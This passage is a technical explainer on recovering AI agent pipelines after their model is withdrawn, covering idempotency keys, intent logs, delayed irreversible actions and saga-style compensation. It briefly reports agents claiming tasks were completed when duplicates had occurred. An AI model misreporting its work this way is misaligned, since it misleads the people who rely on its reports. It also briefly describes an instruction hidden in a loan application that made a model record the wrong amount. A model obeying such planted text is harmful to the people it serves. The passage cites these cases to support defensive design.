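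The *Two Generals problem*, a thought experiment from computer networking, shows why extra confirmations don't produce certainty. Two generals can win only by attacking together, and they communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. One sends "attack at dawn" and won't attack until the other confirms. The other confirms, but won't attack until he knows the confirmation arrived, and so on. No fixed number of messages is enough. If any such plan worked, there would be a shortest one. But the enemy might capture its last messenger, so the plan would have to work without that message, which means it wasn't the shortest.

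A hotel's confirmation can get lost in the same way, but the traveller's problem is easier because the hotel and the runtime don't have to act at the same moment. The hotel has to book the room once, and the runtime can find out later whether it did.

Programmers meet this difficulty in *remote procedure calls*, which let a program call code on another computer as though it were local. A crash in a local call usually takes the caller down too, but a remote computer can fail, or finish the job, while the caller is still waiting. If the call times out, the caller can't tell from the timeout alone whether the request was lost, the reply was lost, or the remote computer is just slow.

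Pat Helland's *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007) is about applications that cannot rely on one transaction across all their systems. Creadore's *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) summarises Helland's paper as emphasising stable identities, explicit boundaries between messages and state, and recovery within the application. For the hotel booking, a stable identity means that every copy of the request carries the same identifier.

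*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that searching for the booking before resending the request can't guarantee exactly one booking. Consider two cases. In one, the network lost the hotel request, which will never run. In the other, the request is stuck in a queue and will run δ seconds after the timeout. Suppose the runtime follows a rule that always gets the room booked within *T* seconds if the request was lost, which it can only do by sending another. Let λ be the delay before a new booking appears in searches. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, every search before the resend comes back empty in both cases, so the runtime resends in both. If the original request was only late, the traveller ends up with two rooms.

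If the hotel guarantees a maximum processing time Δ, it helps for the runtime to wait Δ + λ before searching, but few services publish such a limit. Li tested waiting in a sandbox of simulated services. A two-minute wait gave exactly-once results in 99 per cent of runs when late requests always took 90 seconds, but even a one-hour wait did so in only 84 per cent when the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours.

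Better models don't solve this either. In Li's runs, six leading models duplicated a write only 0.5 per cent of the time when the reply was lost, because they checked first, but 56 per cent of the time when the request was still on its way. Losing its model puts a pipeline at less of a disadvantage here than elsewhere, because the remedy depends on the receiver and ordinary code can apply it.

### Idempotency keys

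An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the receiver carries it out only once, however often it arrives. Li proves that this is sufficient. If the hotel carries out at most one request per key and answers repeats with the original outcome, the runtime can resend the request with the same key until it gets a reply. Resending ensures that the request takes effect, and the shared key prevents it from taking effect more than once.

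In Li's tests with keys available on every write, agents re-sent delayed requests under their original keys 432 times without causing a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68 per cent of 56 resends caused a duplicate. Both resends for which the agent made up a new key also caused duplicates.

The receiver has to implement keys carefully. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a receiver that stores the key in the same database transaction as the effect, so that both or neither survive a crash. A repeated request that arrives during the transaction waits and then gets the original receipt. If a request reuses a key with different content, the receiver rejects it.

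A weaker design checks the key only when a request arrives. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) simulates how this design fails. The retry arrives while the original request is still waiting in a queue. The receiver finds no finished action under that key, so it carries out the retry, then carries out the original without checking again. In the travel example, this would book two rooms under one key.

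### Building the key

The runtime can build the key from three identifiers that it assigns itself:

key = SHA-256(task ID, step ID, intent ID)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length string and always gives the same string for the same input. For the hotel, the identifiers might be "trip-0612", "step-2" and "hotel-1". The last identifies the intent, which is one thing the traveller wants done once, here booking one room for certain nights. A family that needs two rooms needs two intents, "hotel-1" and "hotel-2", which produce two keys. The runtime assigns the identifiers when it first accepts the model's tool request, and saves the key and the exact request in the log. Every retry copies both from the log.

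A key that includes a hash of the model's text is unreliable. If the model writes "Hotel Bellevue" once and "Bellevue Hotel" the next time, the hash changes and the hotel receives what looks like a new order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, the request's content and the time, rounded to an interval. That works for a quick retry by the same agent. After a withdrawal, the interval has passed and a different agent may be doing the work, so the key no longer matches. Xu's runtime leaves out the time and combines its own action identifier with a hash of the content. This key still matches after a long wait, provided the retry uses the saved request and not one newly written by a model.

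Models shouldn't choose keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) told models that a tool call had timed out and gave them the valid key. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reused it in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid one in only 10 of 40. Two related models, Sol and Terra, never made this mistake, but a runtime that attaches the key itself avoids it with any model.

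The runtime may still repeat an action if a replacement model asks for a hotel again and the request is filed as a new one, "hotel-2". Restoring an old checkpoint can also repeat an action. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports a case where a second resume ran the same tool again. Before assigning a new intent, the runtime should search the task's log for a similar action and hold the new request if that action is still unsettled.

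### When keys expire or receivers ignore them

Receivers keep keys for a limited time. The service in Liu and colleagues' test guarantees storage for 24 hours, and after that a reused key offers no protection against duplicates. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days, so a pipeline that waited for its return and then resent the hotel request under the old key could have booked a second room. The entry should therefore include the key's expiry time, and the runtime should resolve unknown outcomes before then.

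Some receivers ignore keys or never get them. In Arslan's system, the runtime records a key for each action, but the proxy that passes calls to outside tools doesn't forward it, so a tool that crashes partway may receive the call twice. Li's sandbox accepts keys on only two of the eleven write operations that need them, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. A developer can check whether a service uses keys by sending the same request twice to its test environment and counting the bookings.

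A conditional request can sometimes replace a key. In Xu's tests, runtimes without keys repeated every alert and ticket update whose reply went missing or came late. They never repeated a status change, because the target accepted the change only if the current status was the one expected. Similarly, a runtime can safely repeat "change this booking from two nights to three", but repeating "add a night" could add a second night. If the hotel doesn't support keys for new bookings, the runtime can put its own reference in a stored field, such as the booking notes, and search for it later.

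### Looking up the booking

*Reconciliation* means comparing the log with the outside system and correcting the log. It is still necessary when keys are used. When Xu kept the log and the keys but switched reconciliation off, no action happened twice, but the outcome was unknown after all 100 crashes that came just after an effect. With reconciliation on, the outcome was known after every such crash.

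The runtime should look up the booking first, because a lookup changes nothing. Resending the request under the same key would also show whether the room was booked, but if the original request never arrived, the resend would book it. That is fine if the trip is going ahead, but with the model gone, there may be no decision on that yet, and the traveller could have to pay $40 to cancel the room.

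Liu and colleagues consider a resend justified in two situations: a valid key protects it, or the evidence rules out both an existing effect and a later one. A search that finds nothing rules out neither. Their scoring, applied to the hotel, shows why:

| Runtime's response | Original request never ran | Original still running | Room exists, search out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 room | 1 room | 1 room |
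| Resend with a new key | 1 room | 2 rooms | 2 rooms |
| Wait | No room, still unresolved | 1 room, still unresolved | 1 room, still unresolved |
| Declare the task finished | No room | 1 room | 1 room |

After a crash like the one in Case B, ordinary code can work through the unsettled entries as follows:

1. Search by key or reference, and compare the guest, dates and price. If they match, save the confirmation number and mark the entry complete.
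2. If the hotel confirms that the request failed and cannot take effect later, mark the entry failed.
3. If the search finds nothing, wait for the hotel's maximum processing time plus any search delay, and search again. A second empty result then means the booking failed. If the hotel states no maximum, leave the entry unknown.
4. Alert a person to any unknown entry well before the key or a cancellation period expires.

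The comparison in step 1 has to cover the booking's details, because a check that only looks for a booking could accept an incomplete one, or one the traveller made by hand. Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that checks whether an action has already happened before retrying it. At their highest fault rate, it cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 per cent on a task that included sending a welcome message, with 25 runs for each method. The wrapper resends whenever the lookup reports that the action hasn't happened, so an out-of-date lookup can still cause a duplicate.

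Some outcomes stay unknown even after a proper query. *FinalityBench* (2026) contains pairs of simulated payments that look identical and return "unknown" from the authoritative status check. In each pair, one payment later settles and the other fails. Creadore's system keeps a separate state for such cases, whereas a runtime that allowed only "complete" and "failed" would have to record one of them without evidence.

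### What an entry must hold

A person or program without the model can act on an entry only if it contains everything the action requires. For the hotel, that might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Hotel, guest, dates, $300 | Finding the booking or resending the request |
| Key and expiry | Hash of the three identifiers; 24 hours | Deciding whether a resend is safe |
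| Result | Confirmation number, once it arrives | Proving that the room exists |
| Effect class | Reversible for $40 | Judging what a mistake would cost |
| Compensation | The hotel's cancellation call and its inputs | Undoing the booking |
| Deadline | Last moment to cancel for $40 | Deciding what to handle first |
| Credential reference | Name of the hotel account in the password vault | Getting access |
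| Purpose | "Room beside the car rental desk" | Deciding whether the booking still makes sense |

Developers can supply several of these fields in advance. In Mohammadi and colleagues' system, each tool has an adapter of about 17 lines of code that declares which resource the tool affects, how to build its key, its effect class and any compensation. The runtime later adds the confirmation number, which is usually needed for a cancellation.

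Only the model can explain why it chose a particular hotel, and it must do so before it is withdrawn. The runtime can require an explanation by adding a "purpose" argument to every booking tool. The explanation may be wrong, so the log should also keep the traveller's original instruction. In one of Arslan's tests, an instruction hidden in a loan application led a model to record a request for €40,000 as €4,000, and every later check used the smaller figure. The model's closing report cannot replace the log. In 90 per cent of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

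The credential field names the account and never contains its password. Whoever takes over needs separate permission to use that account, and the owner should arrange this before anything fails.

### Costs

Logging takes time, but for most agents, model calls take far longer. On Linux, Xu's runtime completed about 42 actions a second with every safeguard on and 319 with none, and the safeguards added roughly 10 kilobytes of storage per action. These safeguards include authorisation checks and tamper protection as well as the log. In Arslan's loan test, processing a typical application took 1.35 seconds for model calls and 0.11 seconds for logging and checks.

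The log can also fail. Xu's runtime does not mark an action complete without saved evidence, and when Xu made saving that evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions ended unresolved. A developer has to decide in advance what happens when the disk is full. For a booking or a payment, it is usually better to stop before sending the request, because an unsent request is easier to deal with than a completed one with no record.

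A log that is complete enough for recovery also contains names, travel dates and private messages. By default, the system in *Agent libOS* reports only identifiers and hashes, and it keeps readable content only if the operator opts in. A hash can confirm that a saved request is unchanged, but nobody can rebuild the request from it. The system also won't continue a task automatically if content it needs is missing. A pipeline that has to survive a withdrawal therefore needs the readable content, at least until the action is settled.

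Some operators must keep records anyway. Arslan notes that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to record events automatically from 2 December 2027, and that financial rules call for firms to protect logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access. For the traveller's trip, the runtime can encrypt the arguments and replace the card number with a reference to the payment provider. After the last cancellation and refund deadlines, it can delete the personal details and keep only the outcome.

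## Holding back actions that cannot be undone

With a good intent log, whoever takes over the trip can find out what the agent did, but they still can't unsend an email. The usual protection is to delay irreversible actions until the rest of the task is secure. If the model is withdrawn partway through, somebody can still cancel everything the agent has done.

The travel example follows this order only because the confirmation email happens to come last. A model that picks its steps one at a time might book the hotel and then email the traveller's aunt to say that a car will collect her on Friday morning. If the model is withdrawn before it rents the car, cancelling the bookings costs $40, but the aunt will still be waiting for a car that was never rented. Ordinary code therefore has to enforce the order, whatever sequence the model chooses.

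### The output commit problem

Engineers faced this problem in crash recovery long before language models. In *rollback recovery*, a system regularly saves copies of its programs' state and restarts from a copy after a crash. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that restarting doesn't reverse the system's effects on the outside world. A printer cannot take back a character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has dispensed. Suppose a cash machine pays out $100, crashes and restarts from a copy saved before the payout. Its records now show the $100 as still in the machine.

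Before sending any output, the system must therefore ensure that it can recover its state at that moment, whatever fails later. This is the *output commit problem*, for which Elnozahy and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. Ensuring recovery adds latency, the time between a program issuing an output and the system releasing it.

An intent log mostly meets this requirement, since the runtime writes each entry to disk before it sends the request. But rollback recovery works only if a program can continue once its state is restored, and an agent without its model can't. So an agent's runtime has to secure both its own state and the later steps that an irreversible action depends on.

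### Two-phase commit and the missing coordinator

*Two-phase commit* makes several databases finish a shared transaction together or not at all. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe the classic version, in which one program, the coordinator, collects the answers and announces the decision. If the airline, the hotel and the car rental company all took part, it would go like this:

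1. The first company to be ready saves its part of the work, enters the "prepared" state and informs the coordinator.
2. The coordinator asks the other two to prepare.
3. Each of them prepares and replies. Until it has prepared, a company can still back out.
4. Once all three have prepared, the coordinator saves the decision to commit and sends it to everyone. If an answer takes too long, it tells everyone to abort.

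With *N* participants this takes 3*N* − 1 messages, so eight for the trip.

Once a company has prepared, it can no longer decide alone whether to commit or cancel. If the coordinator then fails, the airline doesn't know whether the hotel has already received the order to commit. Selling the seat to somebody else could leave the traveller with a hotel but no flight, and charging for it could leave them with only a flight. The airline has to hold the seat until the coordinator comes back.

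Gray and Lamport's remedy, Paxos Commit, uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as *F* + 1 of them do, so three coordinators survive the loss of one. This protects well against machine failures, which mostly happen one at a time. But if all three coordinators rely on the same model to decide whether to commit, its withdrawal would stop them all in the same minute. The decision to commit therefore belongs in ordinary code, with a rule such as "confirm if all three bookings are ready".

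Some agent designs accept the blocking. In *When AI Agents Commit*, a reservation ends only when there is proof that the action went through or was permanently aborted, so it never times out. The paper acknowledges that holding a reservation forever is safe but a "liveness failure", meaning that the work never gets finished. During the June withdrawal, a hotel bound by this rule could have kept a room empty for nineteen days, which few hotels would agree to do for a stranger's software.

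### Reservations that expire

*Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) describes *try-confirm-cancel* for web services, using the example of a trip with two connecting flights. In the "try" step, each airline reserves a seat and returns a link with an expiry time. Once the client has both reservations, it confirms each one through its link. If something fails, the client cancels them. If an airline receives neither a confirmation nor a cancellation before the expiry time, it cancels the reservation itself.

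Not confirming a hold therefore cancels it. In Case A, the holds on the seat and the room would both lapse automatically, at no cost if they are free. Case B also gets easier. If the runtime crashed before the hotel's reply arrived, it hardly matters whether the hotel made the reservation, because an unconfirmed reservation lapses too.

The traveller's actual flight booking does the opposite, because it costs $420 unless someone cancels it in time. If a company offers both a hold and a refundable booking, an agent that might lose its model should take the hold.

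The main danger now comes at confirmation. If the hotel confirms just after the airline's hold has lapsed, the traveller has half a trip again. In Pardon and Pautasso's design, the coordinator reports a 404 if every reservation has lapsed, which leaves nothing half done. If some companies confirmed and others let the hold lapse or can't be reached, it reports a 409 with a log of which did what, and a person has to sort it out.

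To make this rarer, the coordinator may give up early when the holds are close to expiring. If the seat hold ends at noon and confirming both reservations can take ten minutes with retries, the runtime has to start confirming or cancel both by 11:50. Repeating a confirmation does no harm in this design, so a coordinator that crashes halfway can work through the remaining links when it restarts.

Flights can be held this way. Duffel's flight-booking API returns two dates with each held order, according to *Holding Orders and Paying Later*: the payment deadline and the end of the price guarantee. In Duffel's example, the guarantee ends on 1 June and payment is due by 20 June. Between those dates, the seat stays held but the price can change, so Duffel advises fetching the latest price before paying and rejects a payment at the old one. Without a model, the runtime can accept a new price only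 if somebody set a limit in advance.

Duffel warns that a payment may have gone through on the airline's side even after a 500 error. The pipeline therefore needs to log the payment separately and look up whether it went through, as it would for any other action.

### How Atomix delays effects

Many services offer no holds, so the agent's runtime has to delay actions itself. In the Atomix runtime of Mohammadi and colleagues, every tool call passes through an adapter, and effects that belong together form a transaction. A transaction is *open* while the agent is still adding actions to it. It becomes *sealed* when the runtime closes it to further effects, and Atomix aborts the transaction if the agent tries to add one after that. It ends as either *committed* or *aborted*.

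What happens to an action in the meantime depends on its effect class:

| Effect class | When the tool runs | What the model gets back | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a hotel booking | Immediately | The real confirmation | The booking stands | The runtime cancels it |
| Bufferable, such as an itinerary saved to a file | On commit | A notice that the change is staged | The runtime writes the file | The runtime discards the change |
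| Irreversible, such as an email | On commit | A notice that the email is queued | The runtime sends it | The runtime discards it |

Sealing alone doesn't allow a commit, because another agent may be working on the same booking. Atomix numbers work with *epochs*, logical timestamps that only go up. A sealed transaction *T* commits only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* in *R*(*T*).

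- *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that *T* has read or may change, such as the hotel reservation.
- *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among the reads and effects recorded in *T*.
- frontier(*r*) is a counter for resource *r*. The runtime raises it to a value *e* only after every transaction that touches *r* and has an epoch below *e* has committed or aborted.

*T* has to wait until all earlier work on its resources is finished. Suppose the traveller's partner has an agent changing the same hotel reservation at epoch 5, while the trip is at epoch 8. Until the partner's transaction finishes, frontier(hotel) can't rise above 5. The partner's transaction can commit, since 5 ≥ 5, but the trip has to wait. When the partner's agent is done, the frontier rises to 8 and the trip can go ahead. If the partner changed the dates in the meantime, Atomix aborts the trip's transaction as out of date and schedules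 a retry, which for an agent usually means asking the model for a new plan.

Case A is simpler, because nobody else is touching the bookings. When the third model call fails, the car and the closing message are missing, so the transaction is still open, and the runtime aborts it. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, which costs $40. If the model had already written to the aunt, that email would still be in the queue, and the runtime would discard it.

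A developer would have to make two changes to get this result. First, the circuit breaker has to trigger an abort when the model is lost, because Mohammadi and colleagues list failed tools, out-of-date reads and several other reasons for an abort, but not that one. Second, the runtime should seal only after the model has finished its closing message with a normal stop reason. Atomix relies on the surrounding code to seal once no tool call is outstanding, which is also the case after the model vanishes, so a rule that checked only for outstanding calls would seal a half-finished trip and send the email.

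Withdrawal stops all of a team's agents at once, and every transaction they leave open holds up later ones on the same resources. When Mohammadi and colleagues stopped the frontier from advancing in a test of 200 transactions, all of them waited, and when they advanced it too early, all of them committed out of order. The pipeline should abort open transactions promptly so that the sealed ones behind them can finish.

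### What the Atomix tests measured

Mohammadi and colleagues ran Atomix on τ-bench retail, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of a simulated shop. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the agent's steps, and the researchers made tool calls fail at random. A run counted as clean if the task succeeded and left no stray or duplicate effects. In a separate test, they abandoned tasks that had an email waiting to be sent and counted how many went out anyway.

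| Method | Clean runs with 30% of tool calls failing | Emails sent in error, of 500 | Lines of code per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% (17 of 30) | 0 | 17 |
| Checkpoint replay: restore a saved state and run again | 53% (16 of 30) | 200 | – |
| Compensation only | 7% | 400 | about 30 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 | about 50 |
| Locks with a write-ahead log | 3% | 0 | about 30 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | – |

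The remaining methods in the 30 per cent test also stayed between 0 and 7 per cent. Without any faults, Atomix succeeded in six of ten tasks, so the faults seem to have reduced its success rate only slightly, though ten tasks is a small sample. Its one-run lead over checkpoint replay is not meaningful. The two methods differ in the email test, where replay reran some steps, including sending the email, after a failed tool or a timeout.

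The faults affected only tool calls, and GPT-4.1 kept answering throughout. Much of Atomix's success came from retrying failed calls so that the model could continue. A pipeline that has lost its model can't recover this way, so the 57 per cent doesn't predict how an agent would fare after a withdrawal.

The email test comes closer, because it measures only what escapes once a task is over. The researchers aborted 500 tasks, 100 for each of five reasons, which included tool failures and timeouts. Atomix sent none of the 500 emails it should have held back. It sent all 500 in the tasks that finished properly, as did every other method, so it wasn't simply blocking everything. Two other methods also sent none from the aborted tasks, but only after the researchers had written more code for the email tool. Atomix is a prototype that runs as a single process. A version spread over several machines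 would need a shared record of the frontiers and a replicated log.

### Cordon's shadow state and outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays more than Atomix does. File changes go into *shadow state*, a private copy that the agent reads and edits as if it were the original. Actions on outside services go into an *outbox*, a stored list of actions awaiting release. Each entry records the action's destination, content, permission, idempotency key and status, along with the earlier results it drew on. When the task is complete, the runtime checks the file changes and actions together, then either applies the changes and releases the actions or drops both.

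Under Cordon, the flight and hotel bookings would wait in the outbox. In Case A the traveller would owe nothing, because no booking would have left the machine. But the last seat might sell while the agent was still comparing rental cars, and the model would have to plan the whole trip without any confirmation numbers. Atomix secures the seat, but backing out costs $40. The better choice depends on how scarce seats are and how likely the model is to be withdrawn. For most trips, losing the seat is probably the bigger worry.

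Chen and colleagues built Cordon mainly for security. In their main example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a chat message from the summary. Each step looks harmless by itself. On 45 workflows with such risks, an unprotected agent caused the harm every time. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of the 45, and Cordon stopped them all. The researchers built the workflows around harms that spread over several steps, which Cordon is designed to detect, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop other kinds of mistake.

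Their rollback test is more relevant to withdrawal, because no model took part in it. They scripted five failures, such as a bad edit, and ran 15 trials. Cordon undid the failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume in all 15. The restore command of Git, a tool programmers use to keep old versions of files, left a median of 73 differences, and no task could resume. Ordinary code can therefore clean up quickly without a model, as long as the changes are still in the shadow copy.

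### When the next step needs a real answer

Holding an action back doesn't work if the agent needs the reply. For example, if the agent has to find out whether the aunt is free on Friday, the notice "Your email is queued" doesn't help. A model could also mistake "queued" for "sent" and tell the traveller that the email has gone out, so the notice should be worded to prevent that.

Sometimes the agent can ask before it commits to anything. It can first email the aunt to ask about Friday, since asking commits no one to anything. It can also place a hold on a seat, which confirms the price and departure time before anyone buys a ticket.

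Otherwise the developer has to divide the task. The agent settles everything that comes before the irreversible action, takes that action, gets the real reply and opens a new transaction. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agents that keep a memory, enforces this division. If an agent requests an irreversible action while its plan is still tentative, the system refuses and gives the reason. The agent can then commit the plan, abort it or resolve a conflict, and try again. In the paper's example, a refund stays blocked until the agent has settled whether the customer is eligible.

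Once the pipeline passes such a division, everything it did before is final. If the model is withdrawn a minute later, aborting the task will not cancel the flight. The pipeline should therefore divide a task only where the traveller could accept the task stopping. It can divide the task after booking the flight and hotel only if the traveller can manage without the car.

### What the delay costs

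The software that holds back actions adds almost no delay. Atomix takes 7.7 microseconds per step, compared with 0.8 for a plain tool call. Human approval takes longer. When Chen and colleagues required it for every risky action, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, or 23 per cent longer.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, using a policy that makes the agent stop and ask before any action the runtime cannot undo exactly. The agents would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is bearable for a travel booking but probably tiresome for somebody who runs fifty agents.

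The larger drawback is that held actions happen late. A confirmation email can wait an hour, but delaying an urgent action, such as a message that cancels tonight's dinner, does harm. The runtime therefore needs a latest release time for each held action, after which a person decides what to do with it.

A long transaction also leaves more time for the model to be withdrawn before it finishes. If one transaction covers a purchase that needs three weeks of approvals, every held action depends on the model remaining available for those three weeks. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend limiting each transaction to the smallest group of effects that must settle together, usually one phase of the work rather than all of it. The data-analysis agent in Sun, Wang and Li (2026), *Agentic Transaction*, similarly commits after each cycle of exploring, executing and checking, and discards only the cycle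 that failed.

### Wrongly labelled tools

All of this depends on somebody having labelled the email tool as irreversible. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave it the wrong label, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails it should have held. In another test, wrong labels let 17 of 200 irreversible actions through. Conflicting changes also got through in 66 of 200 trials when the description of which resources a tool touches was too narrow. An overly broad description let none through, and its only drawback was waiting.

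It isn't clear how common wrong labels are. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of tools for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect tools to models, and rated each tool from R0, for those that only read, to R4, for those with irreversible effects. For 481 of the tools, they could compare their ratings with hints supplied by the tools' developers. The two differed for 118. Following the hints would have allowed actions without approval for 20 tools where the registry required it, and the reverse was true for 41.

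Sufi, one of the registry's makers, reviewed a sample of it, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. The resulting ratings matched the registry's on 75 of 148 tools, and nearly all the others were stricter. Waghmare and Sufi say these are not accuracy rates, since neither set of ratings is the truth. But agreement on only half the sample is not encouraging for a developer who has to choose one label per tool.

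Whether a tool's action can be undone depends on the circumstances. An edit to a file can be reversed from a saved copy until a colleague edits the same file. After that, restoring the copy erases the colleague's work. The registry listed Git's commit command as exactly recoverable, but the researchers found an exception in their own test when a merge was in progress.

If it is unclear whether a tool's actions can be undone, the runtime should treat the tool as irreversible. The registry does this for any tool without a rating or a trusted hint. If that assumption is wrong, an action is delayed unnecessarily, but wrongly treating a tool as reversible could let the pipeline send an email that cannot be recalled.

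### An approved email with no model left to send it

Suppose the agent has booked the car as well, the transaction has passed its checks, and the model disappears before the email leaves. The email should still go out. Releasing it takes only ordinary code, and the traveller has a complete trip to hear about. Cordon's rules for restarting after a crash show which unfinished tasks code can settle alone:

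| State before the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that anything ran | Aborts |
| Executing, with some results | Leaves it to a person, because nobody can prove how far it got |
| Being checked | Checks again |
| Checked, but not finished | Finishes if the staged files still match the saved plan, and otherwise rolls back |
| Committed | Deals only with outbox entries that are still unfinished |

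An entry that Cordon hasn't sent stays in the outbox. Cordon doesn't resend an entry that it may have already sent unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

Atomix can hold back and release actions without a model, unless the check before release uses one. Atomix can't determine whether a booking makes sense, so the developer supplies a function to check it. The obvious way to write this function is to have it call a language model, and if that model is the one that was withdrawn, the finished trip stays stuck in the queue. The developer can avoid this by using fixed rules, such as requiring the hotel dates to match the flight, or a model from a different provider.

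Approvals can also go out of date. Cordon ties each one to one action, one destination and a time window, and a task may commit only if it fits the user's wishes, permissions and policy when it commits. An email sent an hour late is fine, but one that says "your flight is tomorrow" and goes out after four days of repairs is worse than no email. The runtime should therefore check the window again just before release and pass expired entries to a person.

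An outbox with two irreversible actions can also fail halfway. Say it contains a bank transfer and an email that tells a tour guide "your deposit is on its way". Atomix releases such actions one after another. If the email goes out and the bank refuses the transfer, Atomix retries a few times, then stops and records which action went out and which failed. The order of release matters more when the model has been withdrawn, because the agent can no longer write to the guide and explain. The transfer should therefore go before the email that announces it.

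## Undoing the steps already completed

An outbox can hold back an email, but the agent had to book the flight and the hotel to secure them. When the model disappears in Case A, the traveller has already paid $720. Somebody can still complete the trip or cancel it, and cancelling is easier for ordinary code.

### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the standard method in 1987, for database jobs that run too long to lock other users out until they finish. A *saga* splits such a job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ. Each step commits separately, so it takes effect at once and other people can see it. Each step *T*ᵢ also has a compensation *C*ᵢ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the saga compensates for the earlier steps in reverse order:

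*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The failed step needs no compensation, because each step either takes full effect or has none.

In the travel example, *T*₁ books the flight, *T*₂ books the hotel, *T*₃ rents the car and *T*₄ sends the email. The model is withdrawn before it requests *T*₃, so the runtime treats *T*₃ as failed. It cancels the hotel (*C*₂) and then the flight (*C*₁), as Atomix does when it aborts.

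Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory, distinguish two kinds of recovery. *Backward recovery* returns a system to an earlier correct state. *Forward recovery* repairs the current state and carries on from there. Cancelling the trip is backward recovery, and renting the missing car is forward recovery. (Colombo and Pace trace compensation itself to forward recovery, because it adds a new action and erases nothing, but descriptions of sagas usually call it backward.)

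A runtime that has lost its model is much better equipped for backward recovery than for finishing the task. It needs only the steps already taken to cancel the task, and these are in the intent log. Finishing requires the remaining steps, which an agent that picks steps one at a time may never have written down.

### The point of no return

Some tasks reach a point after which finishing makes more sense than reversing. Microsoft's design guide *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the step at that point the *pivot*. Steps before the pivot have compensations, but those after it must all complete, so the developer makes them safe to repeat until they succeed.

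Suppose the car rental company gives no refunds. Renting the car is then the pivot. If the model is withdrawn before the agent rents the car, the runtime cancels the flight and the hotel. If the model is withdrawn afterwards, the runtime should send the confirmation email and finish, but it can only do that if it already has an email to send. A pipeline that might lose its model should therefore prepare everything the later steps need before it takes the pivot step. Here, the model would write the email before the agent pays for the car, or the developer would supply a template.

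A task can also pass its pivot without doing anything, because a deadline expires. Suppose the car would cost $150 (another invented price) and the airline refunds nothing after 24 hours:

| | Within 24 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for the $300 hotel | $260 | $260 |
| Refund for the $420 flight | $420 | $0 |
| Cost of cancelling both | $40 | $460 |
| Refunds given up plus the car, if the traveller finishes | $830 | $410 |

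The last row shows the traveller's effective cost of finishing. Within 24 hours, finishing means giving up $680 in refunds and spending $150 on the car. A day later, it means giving up only $260 in refunds, because the $420 for the flight is gone either way. A traveller who now values the trip at only $600 should cancel if the choice comes within 24 hours, but finish if it comes a day later. Code can calculate these amounts from the log, but not what the trip is worth to the traveller, who has to set that figure in advance or make the choice.

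### What compensation restores

Compensation leaves a trace of both the change and its reversal, whereas a database rollback leaves neither. Colombo and Pace give the example of reversing a bank transfer by sending the money back. Even without a fee, the account now shows two transfers it otherwise wouldn't. After the hotel cancellation, the traveller's card statement shows a charge of $300 and a refund of $260, and the hotel still has the traveller's details. If the traveller changes their mind, the room may be gone or the fare may have risen.

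The aim is therefore to reach a state that the owner can accept, which may take actions that have no counterpart in the original task. In Colombo and Pace's example of an online bookshop, cancelling an order means checking whether the courier can still stop the parcel. The customer may pay a fee if it can be stopped, and otherwise the shop sends an apology. Restocking the book also includes emailing the customer to say that the order has failed. The travel agent's compensation for the flight should include a similar message, since a traveller who doesn't know about the cancellation may still go to the airport.

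Compensations also don't have to run in exact reverse order. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* suggests running some of them in parallel, or starting with the system that tolerates inconsistency least. The flight and hotel cancellations don't depend on each other, so if the airline's free cancellation period ends in ten minutes, the runtime should cancel the flight first, even though reverse order would start with the hotel.

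The same guide warns against cancelling too readily. A customer who has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel would probably prefer another hotel to losing the flights. Microsoft recommends leaving that choice to the customer.

### Robust Agent Compensation

A conventional saga has a fixed list of steps, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), the recovery system by Perera and colleagues, gets around this by building the rollback from what the agent actually did. It attaches to existing agents without changes to their code and works like this:

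1. An *interceptor*, a piece of code around every tool, logs each call as pending, runs the tool and saves the result.
2. If the tool reports an error, RAC retries with increasing delays, unless the error looks permanent. It judges this from error codes and with the help of a language model.
3. If retrying fails, RAC prompts a model to find an alternative tool.
4. If that fails too, RAC rebuilds the sequence of completed actions from the log and sorts it so that it undoes each action before anything that action depended on. For each one it looks up the compensation, fills in the inputs and runs it.
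5. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the conversation, so that the agent can take both into account.

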